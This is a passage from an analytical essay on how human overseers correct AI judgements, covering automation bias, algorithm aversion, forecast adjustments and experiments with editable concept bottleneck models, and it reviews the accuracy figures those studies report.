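Skitka's second experiment tested several stronger measures on 144 students, using the same simulator and another six wrong instructions. Students with ordinary training followed 3.8 of the six on average. Those who were taught about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, followed 2.6. This training had no effect on errors of omission. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reliably reduce either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen.

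A second student in the crew made no difference, perhaps because people put in less effort when they share a task. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so a partner with nothing else to do might have helped. Still, hospitals and agencies that add a second reviewer may not catch more errors.

The result for training fits the view of Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that people need to see specifically how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong, and that just telling them AI can be wrong isn't enough. The team is developing a training programme for teachers on this basis.

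### Deciding first

Another remedy is to have the overseer record her own judgement before she sees the model's. She then has to look at the evidence, and any disagreement becomes obvious. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Designs that made people think before accepting the AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation with it, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

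This remedy suits intermediate judgements in that a radiologist can say within seconds whether she sees a spur. But if she does this for every value, the model saves her no work on the features. A sensible compromise is to ask for her view first only on the values most worth correcting, chosen by one of the methods that Shin and colleagues compared. Deciding first also doesn't help someone who sees that the model disagrees and defers to it.

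### Accountability

Holding people accountable for their decisions has reduced errors among students but not clearly among professionals. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots, it had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already know that lives depend on their work. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had held them accountable. But the feeling may not have caused the checking, because conscientious pilots are likely both to feel accountable and to check.

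The way overseers are held accountable can also lead them to let errors through. If a hospital blames a radiologist for overruling a model that was right, but not for accepting one that was wrong, she has a reason to defer to the model.

### Added friction

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend building friction into the software. A *reflection machine* prompts the overseer to think critically about a decision, and *defeaters* give her reasons to doubt the system's recommendation. Defeaters in particular target deference, because they give her a reason to follow the evidence. So far, the case for both rests mainly on reasoning about how the bias works.

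Any remedy that makes people more suspicious could also lead them to reject correct judgements, especially if they already lean towards algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even where an algorithm is more accurate. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, participants who read the "20% wrong" warning did no worse than the others on the pictures that the AI got right. But most of those pictures had a clear majority of one colour, so people could easily see that the AI was right. When that is harder to see, a warning could raise an overseer's damage rate as well as her repair rate.

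## Why overseers change judgements that were right

An overseer may change correct judgements for several reasons, including suspicion of the model. How to prevent the damage depends on the reason.

### Aversion, overconfidence and good reasons

A planner whose software forecasts next week's umbrella sales might change the forecast out of algorithm aversion, a preference for relying on a person even when a program is more accurate. She might instead change it out of *overconfidence*, trusting a hunch more than her past hunches justify, and she would then have overruled a colleague's forecast just as readily. Or she might know about a festival that the software didn't account for. Raising the forecast is then reasonable given what she knows, even if the organisers later cancel the festival and the software's figure turns out to be closer.

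A log of overrides doesn't show which of these reasons led to each one. To detect aversion, researchers have to compare how people treat the same advice from a person and from a program, and the results are mixed. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites an influential set of papers in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes relied more on human judgement than on the algorithm's. It also cites experiments on logic problems in which people agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a human, even after they saw the system make mistakes.

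The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* observes that most research on algorithm aversion concerns predictions of future outcomes, such as a student's performance, which any forecaster often gets wrong. Research on automation bias mostly concerns diagnosis and flying, where the person could in principle check the answer. If the kind of task matters, overseers should be more willing to reject a risk score or a sales forecast than a list of features in an x-ray.

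### Fact-checkers who overrule a confident AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid 1,501 people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, could search the web and earned a bonus for each right answer. Beside each statement, they saw a probability that it was true, generated by the language model GPT-4o. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

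People got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by always following the AI. They did better than the AI when it put the probability at 50%, getting 62% of those statements right. When it put the probability above 69% or below 33%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

In a second round, another 2,000 people tried several ways of dividing the work.

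| Who decided | Did people see the AI's probability? | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People | No | 68.9% |
| People | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI | | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | No | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | Yes | 74.9% |

Seeing the AI's probability helped people, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone. In the best arrangement, people judged only the cases where the AI was less confident, and seeing its probability made almost no difference on those. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found that human fact-checkers were more accurate than an AI on the cases where the AI was less confident.

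Agarwal and colleagues then asked whether people gave too much weight to their own evidence or too little to the AI's, which they call *AI neglect*. A simple version of their model uses odds, so that a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1:

$$\text{final odds} = (\text{AI's odds})^b \times (\text{own odds})^c.$$

If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources of evidence are independent, the ideal weights are $b = c = 1$. The fact-checkers had $b = 0.8$ and $c = 1.6$, so they gave the AI's evidence slightly too little weight and their own far too much. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, and a person's own evidence alone gives it a 20% chance. The ideal combined odds are $9 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 2.25$, or a 69% chance that the statement is true, so she should side with the AI. With the fact-checkers' weights, she gets 39% and overrules the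 AI.

In a fuller version of the model, removing the overconfidence raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2, while removing the AI neglect raised it by only 0.1. People were too sure of themselves, since 29% of the statements they marked as definitely false were true.

An earlier study of radiologists, which Moehring also worked on, found the reverse, with $b = 0.26$ and $c = 0.87$. With those weights, the person in the example would arrive at 35% and again overrule the AI, but because she largely discounted its evidence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. AI neglect doesn't prove algorithm aversion, because people often give too little weight to advice from other people too.

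In Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring says the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although much of their evidence was the same because both were looking at the same x-ray. The AI alone was better than about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet access to it did not improve their accuracy on average. They became more accurate when it was confident and less accurate when it was unsure. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls treating overlapping evidence as independent "correlation neglect", and argues that the value of an AI's help depends on both how good the AI is and how much its information overlaps with the person's.

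Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of using a better model, assuming that people would respond to a given probability as they had before. On their sample, letting people decide after seeing GPT-4o's probability would be 0.8 percentage points more accurate than using GPT-4o alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right 86.4% of the time with web access, letting people decide would be 3.4 points less accurate than using the model alone. The best arrangement with GPT-5.6 Sol would still leave 13.9% of statements to people, but would improve on the model's accuracy by only about 0.4 points.

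### The freedom to adjust a prediction

Designers sometimes let people edit a prediction because this makes people more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested how letting people make such changes affects accuracy.

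Researchers asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each pupil. Participants chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that the two sources were equally accurate on average, and the predictions were nearly identical. One group had to submit the prediction as it was, while the other could change it freely.

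People chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its prediction and 73% of the time when they could change it. They also felt more confident in predictions they could change. But those predictions were less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentile ranks, compared with 17.4 for the group that could change nothing.

This loss is small, and algorithm aversion can't easily explain it. Most participants preferred the model, and those who could make changes adjusted its predictions as often as another person's, but by smaller amounts.

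The arithmetic is slightly different here from the right-or-wrong judgements considered earlier, since a numerical prediction is almost never exactly right. Let $e$ be the amount by which the truth exceeds the prediction, and $\Delta$ the overseer's adjustment, so that the new error is $e - \Delta$. Her adjustments reduce the average squared error only if

$$2 \times \text{average of } (e\Delta) > \text{average of } (\Delta^2).$$

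If the model doesn't lean in one direction, an overseer's adjustments can reduce the average error only if she knows something about where the model is wrong. When her adjustments are unrelated to its errors, the left side is zero and every adjustment adds to the average error.

The participants seem to have known very little about which predictions were far off. They adjusted 60% of the predictions with large errors (26 ranks or more) and 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the ones with large errors. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed as an emergency brake, but the participants had only the nine facts that the model had already used, and no feedback on their accuracy. A large error would often mean that a pupil had done unusually well or badly for someone with that profile, which participants could not have known from those facts.

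In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* may explain why they adjusted 63% of the predictions. It argues that people who are responsible for a decision feel a strong need to contribute, and that merely approving a machine's answer feels wrong to them. If so, letting overseers edit predictions encourages them to make changes whether or not they have anything to add.

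### Sales forecasts

Demand planning, as in the umbrella example, is probably the best-documented case of people correcting an intermediate judgement in the workplace. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of these corrections in four companies. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes for practitioners the research, which drew on more than 60,000 forecasts from a retailer and from makers of food, medicines and cleaning products.

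On average the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts. The food company adjusted 91%, while the retailer, which made over 26,000 forecasts a week, adjusted about 8%. The pharmaceutical company spent about 80 hours of its managers' time a month on meetings to review forecasts.

Outside the retailer, adjustments reduced the mean absolute percentage error, the average error as a percentage of actual sales, by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm. Fildes and Goodwin explain that planners who make a big change risk embarrassment in front of senior managers, so they tend to make one only when they have reliable news. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job. They could also find a story to explain every wiggle in a sales graph, including the random ones, which made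 them overconfident.

Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, and more than a third of the upward adjustments outside the retailer were in the wrong direction. If the software forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580, the error grows from 20 units to 70. An adjustment in the right direction can also do harm, but only if it is more than twice as large as the error it is meant to fix. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that if planners had made only their downward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. They ask for better evidence before each upward adjustment but don't recommend a ban, since most companies need to allow for things like promotions.

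The retailer's upward adjustments more than doubled the error, from 32% to 65%, but the planners were often not trying to predict sales. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. This may have been a sensible stock level, but they still called it a forecast, and other managers could have taken it for the most likely sales figure and based decisions on it. The same could happen with any intermediate judgement. If a radiologist thinks a spur unlikely but enters "spur: present" to be on the safe side, she has changed what the value means, but the model will still use it as if she had judged a spur to be present.

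### Information the model lacks

In the planners' best adjustments, as in the festival example, the planner knew of an event that the software had not taken into account. Such private information is the main reason an override can beat a model that is usually more accurate than the overseer. An overseer with an extra fact needs only to judge roughly how much it matters, whereas one who has the same information as the model has to process it better than the model does, which is becoming harder.

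*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses human judgement to separate cases that "look the same" to an algorithm. Suppose 100 families have identical records, so any model based on those records must give them all the same score. If the families that worry a screener most come to harm more often, she knows something the records don't contain. If they don't, her changes to their scores add only noise.

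A fault in Allegheny County's child welfare tool created an unplanned test of whether staff use their own knowledge. For some families, the software read zeros instead of the recorded values, so the risk score it displayed was wrong, though usually close to the correct one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the displayed scores with scores recalculated later.

Screeners often noticed when a score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15 out of 20, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. They seem to have been right to do so, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

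Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The highest scores triggered a flag, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a flagged family. They investigated 66% of all flagged referrals and 57% of those that the fault had wrongly flagged, so they were somewhat more willing to go against a wrong flag but still followed it more often than not.

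The screeners had not simply ignored the tool. After the county introduced it, the share of the highest-risk referrals that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The paper attributes their success partly to access to the call and the original records, and partly to years of experience of deciding without a score. Newer staff might not do as well. The screen displayed only the score, which may also have mattered. A list of the inputs could have exposed the wrong zeros, but screeners might also have trusted the list and stopped looking at the records. Showing overseers a model's intermediate judgements could likewise help them find errors or lead them to check less.

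This is strong evidence that experienced staff can catch a malfunction, since it comes from real decisions about families, but weaker evidence that they could improve on a tool that works properly. The screeners' advantage came partly from records that the software should have read correctly. The study also counts a score as wrong when it differs from the recalculated score, which can be a poor guide to a particular child's risk.

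### Asking only for what the overseer knows

Even people with private information may use it badly. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes a model in which people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with the same weights whether or not they know anything extra. Suppose the planner always enters the midpoint of the two predictions. She will change good forecasts too much and bad ones too little. In an ordinary week, the software forecasts 200 umbrellas, and she enters 220 because she has a hunch that it will be 240, with no information to support it. In the festival week, she correctly expects 280 but enters 240, and the shop runs out.

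One solution is to ask the overseer how much the model should change its judgement to allow for information that only she has. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, call this a *private information adjustment* when it is applied to an algorithm's forecast. They prove that if people make random errors, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast.

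A simplified case shows why. Suppose that sales depend on an ordinary level $A$, which the software estimates correctly, and on a festival effect $P$, which only the planner knows about. To give a complete forecast, she has to estimate both, and she makes random errors $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{complete forecast} = (A + u) + (P + v).$$

Subtracting the software's estimate of $A$ from her complete forecast leaves $P + u + v$, whereas if she gives only the adjustment, the software gets $P + v$. The error $u$ disappears because she no longer estimates the ordinary level, which the software does better. For example, let $A$ be 200 and $P$ be 80, so that the shop will sell 280 umbrellas. If she puts the ordinary level at 170 and the festival effect at 90, her complete forecast is 260. Adding only her 90 to the software's 200 gives 290, which is closer to actual sales.

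If she made no random errors, the two questions would work equally well. The method also depends on her knowing what the software has already taken into account. If the software has accounted for the festival, her 90 counts it twice, much as the radiologists counted the same x-ray twice. An interface that has a field for private information should therefore list what the model has used.

The same question would suit other intermediate judgements. Instead of asking a screener for a new risk score, the software could prompt her to enter what she knows that the records don't show and how far that should move the score. This would also give her a reason to leave the score alone when she has nothing to add.

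### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Having a lot of extra information doesn't guarantee good overrides. In some places, an algorithm recommends whether a bail judge should release a defendant before trial. The judges' overrides are difficult to evaluate because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

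An average over all the judges would have hidden the ones who helped. An organisation would lose something by banning overrides or by letting everyone make them. It would do better to record each overseer's overrides and how they turned out, though this is hard when the override itself hides the outcome. Fildes and Goodwin also recommend recording the reason for every adjustment. In their survey of forecasters, 69% said their companies did this, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively.

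### When people and AI together beat both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest comparison of people, AI systems and the two together. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments and reports effects as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. A $g$ of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

People working with AI did much better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results mostly concern final answers and are weaker evidence about corrections that a model goes on to use.

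Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at both of these:

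| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the break-even ratio of repair rate to damage rate was also the same, about 2.7. The results differed because of the people's corrections. On the birds, they raised accuracy from 73% to 90%, so they must have repaired at least 17 of every 27 wrong answers. On the reviews, they damaged more answers than they repaired.

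The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI lowered performance on decisions, where people chose from fixed options ($g = -0.27$). It seemed to raise performance when they created something, such as a text or an image ($g = 0.19$), but this gain could be due to chance. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

Later evidence on the overall loss is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies, and still found a loss ($g = -0.35$). This figure is based on 171 results, because most of the 420 included papers did not test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small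 samples by hand.

The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. The finding fits the fact-checking experiment, where people were most useful on the statements the AI was unsure about. People can also help by choosing between AI systems' answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly, against about three-quarters for the best AI on the team and just over a third for the people alone. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both of the AI systems' answers, so the people helped mainly by picking the right one.

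When judgements are combined by a fixed method, nobody has to decide when to override the model. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which pooling the answers of doctors and AI systems was more accurate than relying on either group. Doctors and AI systems tended to make different mistakes, so the mistakes partly cancelled out. For intermediate judgements, this suggests averaging an overseer's value with the model's, unless she has information that the model lacks.

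## Experiments in which people corrected concepts

To test the whole argument for correction, researchers have to let people change a model's concepts, then recalculate its answer and check whether both the model and the people become more accurate. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that did this, one with clinicians and one with people playing blackjack.

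### Clinicians and blackjack players

Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs of skin, each showing either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model predicted 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and suggested a diagnosis. Its diagnosis was right for 88.5% of its test images but only 70% of those in the study. The clinicians could change each concept's value with a slider from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), which updated the model's diagnosis. They then gave their own diagnosis and could follow the model's first suggestion, follow an updated one or ignore the model. Half of them also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a prediction.

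In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack without betting. From the second game on, a model read the cards and suggested a move. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Furby and colleagues counted a move as right if it matched a published strategy guide, so luck with the cards didn't affect the score.

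Half the players had an accurate model, which got 99.8% of concepts and 98.9% of moves right in testing. The others had a degraded model, trained on cards whose aces and sevens looked different from those in the games. It got 96.4% of concepts right, but only 81.3% of moves. (When Furby and colleagues discuss trust, they mistakenly give the two concept accuracies as move accuracies.) Some players saw only the suggested move, some also saw the concepts, and 52 could change them.

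### What people changed

Seven of the 12 clinicians and 23 of the 52 players made changes, so just over half of the people who had sliders never used them. The clinicians made 93 changes on 32 of their 120 images, and the players made 243 changes on only 60 moves.

Many of these changes were probably made to see how the model would respond. Furby and colleagues counted a change as an attempt to fix an error if the person moved the concept only once and left it close to 0 or 1, and counted all other changes as exploration. By this rule, 48 of the clinicians' 93 changes and 83 of the players' 243 were attempts to fix an error. The rule is rough, since a clinician who sets a concept to 0.7 may be correcting it while unsure.

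Players seem to have responded to the model's accuracy. With the degraded model, 72 of 159 changes looked like attempts to fix an error, compared with 11 of 84 with the accurate one. Players made fewer changes as the games went on, except where the model had a concept wrong, where they kept making about two each time. This suggests that they were noticing errors and hadn't simply lost interest in the sliders.

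### Better concepts without better answers

The clinicians' changes mostly made the concepts more accurate, but the model's answers didn't improve. The answers stayed roughly as good with up to three changes per image and tended to get worse with more. The accurate blackjack model's answers got slightly worse and then much worse as players changed more concepts, although the error bars were wide. Only the degraded blackjack model's answers stayed as good or improved.

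Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models weigh concepts differently. A clinician may correct the feature that would decide the diagnosis for her, even though $f$ gives it hardly any weight. In support of this, only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes and 29 of the players' 243 altered the model's answer.

Low carry-through can explain why answers stayed level, but not why they got worse. Some changes must have turned right answers into wrong ones. The cause could be leakage, corrections that fixed one of two errors that had been cancelling out, or probing, where people change a value to see what happens. For example, a player who holds 14 might set the total to 20 without believing it, and the suggested move would then be wrong for the real hand. Most changes to the accurate model looked like probes, so the drop in its accuracy is weak evidence about corrections. Running oracle corrections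 on the same photographs would have helped show whether the fault lay in the clinicians' values or in how the model used them.

The break-even condition also predicts part of the pattern. At 98.9% accuracy, changes help only if the repair rate for final answers is nearly 90 times the damage rate, so even careful players would probably have made the accurate model worse. At 81.3%, the ratio only has to exceed about 4. The result for the skin model is the most discouraging because experts made the corrections and the model was right on just 70% of the images, so the ratio only had to exceed 2.3.

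The clinicians' own diagnoses were 78.3% accurate, better than the model's. Clinicians who changed concepts averaged 78.6%, and those who didn't averaged 78.0%. No clinician worked without the model, so we can't tell whether it helped any of them.

The players' accuracy varied more. In the first game, before they had any help, they chose the right move 74.4% of the time. The table shows their accuracy afterwards.

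| What players had | Accurate model | Degraded model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, made no changes | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, made changes | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, made no changes | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, made changes | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players did better when they could see the concepts than when they saw only the suggested move. The difference was significant in a one-tailed test ($p = 0.042$), which looks for an effect in one direction only, but it wouldn't have been in the stricter two-tailed version. Being able to change the concepts had no clear further effect. Players who made changes averaged 84.7%, and everyone else averaged 83.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The paper's accuracy table has these two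 figures the other way round, but only this order fits the overall average of 83.6%.)

With the degraded model and no saliency maps, players who made changes beat those who didn't by nearly nine points. This is the most promising comparison in the study, but it splits a group of only 13 people, who chose for themselves whether to use the sliders. Players who understood blackjack better may also have been more willing to correct the model when it misread a card.

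### Whether correcting a model improves trust in it

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people agreed with the model. Clinicians agreed with its first answer on 65.6% of the images where they changed a concept and on 81.8% of the others. Since the model was right on 70% of the images, Furby and colleagues took this as a sign that clinicians trusted it too much when they made no changes, and that making changes helped them trust it as much as its accuracy warranted, which is called *calibrated trust*.

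This doesn't follow from the figures. A clinician who already disagrees with the model has more reason to move a slider, so the disagreement may have led to the changes. If clinicians mostly changed concepts on images where the model was wrong, the model would have been right on more than 70% of the images they left unchanged, and agreeing with it on 81.8% of those might have been roughly appropriate. Even an agreement rate equal to the model's accuracy wouldn't show that clinicians agreed with it when it was right. If a model gets seven answers out of ten right, someone who accepts seven may have accepted four right answers and three wrong ones.

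Furby and colleagues also report that agreement rose by almost 13 points after the clinicians made changes, but they counted a match with any answer the model gave along the way. A clinician who has seen more answers is more likely to match one of them. Agreement with the model's last answer was still 65.6%.

In the blackjack study, on the 60 moves where players changed something, they agreed with the model's first suggestion 46 times (76.7%) and with its last one 50 times (83.3%). Because accuracy didn't improve significantly, Furby and colleagues warn that changing concepts can lead to over-trust. But a player who had already decided to stand could have moved the sliders until the model suggested standing, and in that case the agreement would be weak evidence of trust.

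The larger problem may have been that the players' trust hardly depended on the model's quality. They agreed with the accurate model about 80% of the time and with the degraded one about 75%, though the accurate model was right far more often. Some players may have been following their own strategy.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, partly in response to weaknesses they saw in earlier studies. They object that Furby and colleagues had only 13 players in each group and gave them sliders for yes-or-no facts, where a value of 0.6 is hard to interpret. They add that the study of clinicians had no comparison group that saw the model's answer without editable concepts.

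In Bogani and colleagues' own experiment, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. People could switch each of the model's six concepts on or off. The researchers assigned people different amounts of help, mostly at random.

| Help | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
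|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On the email task, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none. On the bird task, only the kinds that included concepts improved results significantly. Results did not differ significantly between the three kinds of help on either task, so letting people edit the concepts had no measurable benefit over just showing them.

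People changed wrong concept values more often than right ones. On the birds, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. On the emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Because these concepts are yes-or-no, we can treat the percentages as repair and damage rates for judgements, provided that people left their changes in place. By the break-even condition, such changes make the concepts more accurate only if the model has less than 87% of the bird values right, or less than 71% of the email values. Judging by the precision and recall that Bogani and colleagues report, the model got about 90% of concept values right on its full set of test emails. People who edited typical emails at these rates would therefore have damaged more values than they repaired. The emails in the experiment were harder than typical ones, so the net effect there is unclear.

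The email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were also vaguer. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts themselves, they at first agreed on 74% of the email values, compared with 90% of the bird values. Some of the apparent damage on the emails may therefore just be a difference of opinion.

People's final answers were correct for 88% of birds when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had changed none. For the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them, accuracy on the birds was 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the model's answer, a difference that was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.049$).

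Leaving these people out undoes the random assignment, because those who remain may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference on the emails, so care alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Their reply is reasonable but not decisive, since careful people may have an advantage only where there is something clear to look at. Bogani and colleagues conclude that editable concepts help when the task feels hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people actually use them. This is plausible, but the two tasks differ in many other ways, so experiments on other tasks would have to confirm it.

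Bogani and colleagues removed the senders' addresses so that people couldn't judge an email by something outside the model's concepts. This made the comparison cleaner, but it probably also made corrections less useful than they could be, because it took away information that people had and the model didn't.

Trust in the model, as measured by a questionnaire, did not differ significantly overall between the kinds of help. But on one statement, that the model could do the task better than a novice, people who had edited concepts gave it lower scores than people who saw only its answer. The difference was half a point on a seven-point scale for the emails and one point for the birds.

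Bogani and colleagues also tested whether wrong concepts lead people to reject right answers, using only bird photographs that the model had classified correctly. Among people who could see the concepts but not edit them, each additional wrong concept appeared to make them less likely to accept the model's answer. Among people who could edit the concepts, wrong ones made almost no difference. Being able to correct wrong concepts may therefore keep people from rejecting right answers because of them, but the difference between the two groups was only just significant, the analysis was exploratory, and no photograph in it had more than two wrong concepts.

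### Telling a model where to look

People can also steer a model without changing any of its judgements. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always ...*, used a bird classifier that compares patches of a photograph with patches of labelled photographs. Eighteen people, most of them graduate students in machine learning, had to decide whether its original answer was right. In one version they could pick the patches it should use and see what it answered then. They were right 73.57% of the time with this feature and 72.68% without it, a difference well within chance. (Furby and colleagues cite the two figures the wrong way round.)

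The feature mainly affected how people judged the model's reliability. They rejected the model's original wrong answer 65.43% of the time when picking new patches changed it to the right species, but only 52.55% of the time when the answer stayed the same. An answer that stays the same after a few edits looks trustworthy, but a model can be consistently wrong. The same could happen with concepts, since a wrong answer also stays the same after most corrections when carry-through is low.

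Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could add little by pointing at the birds because the birds were already large and central in the photographs.

### When people know something the model doesn't

The clearest gains came from a system that recommends research papers. *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that summarises a user's interests as a list of concepts, taken from papers the user has chosen, and ranks new papers by those concepts. Twenty computer science researchers edited their lists by deleting wrong or redundant concepts, adding missing ones, and marking which to favour or exclude. After these edits, their recommendations improved by 20% to 47% on three measures of how high the papers they saved were ranked.

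The researchers also used a rival system without concepts, in which they could only exclude some of the papers it had started from. Its recommendations improved by 18% to 40%, which was not significantly different from the gain with editable concepts. The experiment therefore shows that people can steer a recommender well, but not that editable concepts are a better way to do it.

Both gains are easy to understand because researchers are rarely wrong about which topics interest them, and those interests also determine whether a recommendation is good. A clinician, by contrast, can be wrong about whether a patch of skin is scaly. The recommendation model also had room to improve, since only about 74% of the concepts on its initial lists were accurate and not redundant.

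People also did well when they edited the model's rule instead of its judgements about a single case. In an experiment that Furby and colleagues discuss, the models had learned from misleading photographs. In one training set, for instance, every keyboard appeared with a cat, so the model learned to treat "cat" as evidence of a keyboard. Thirty machine-learning researchers and practitioners saw the ten concepts that counted most towards the affected class and removed those that didn't belong. Removing a concept sets its weight in $f$ to zero for every future photograph.

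The 30 people took about 34 seconds per model and removed between three and four concepts. On new photographs without the misleading feature, accuracy for the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9% on average, and everyone improved their models overall. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy slightly, to 60.4%. A program that chose which concepts to remove by checking the results on the new photographs reached 74.0%, so people came close to the best that removal could achieve. Further training on the new kind of photograph reached 82.4%.

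These people had no special skill at recognising keyboards. They knew that a keyboard doesn't need a cat, which the training photographs could not have taught the model, and they had to apply that knowledge only once. A clinician who corrects images one at a time has to find a new error in each, and each correction helps only one patient. Editing the rule can also do more harm, because removing a concept that matters would make every later answer worse.

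However, removing a concept may not remove its influence. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention* points out that other concepts may still carry the same information. For example, if the "sofa" concept also responds to cats, the model can still use the presence of a cat after someone has deleted the "cat" concept. The paper proposes having an expert remove the misleading concepts, then retraining the model on data rebalanced to weaken the link between those concepts and the answer.

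## Correcting the reasoning of a language model

Suppose a language model has to find the area in square feet of a patio that is 8 slabs wide and 20 slabs long, where each slab is 18 inches square. The model writes that the patio is 14 feet wide, that it is 30 feet long, and that its area is therefore 420 square feet. The correct width is 12 feet, which makes the area 360 square feet. If an overseer changes 14 to 12 in the first step, the area in the last step remains 420. A concept bottleneck model would recalculate its answer from the edited concepts, but with a language model someone has to delete the steps that relied on the mistake and have the model write them again.

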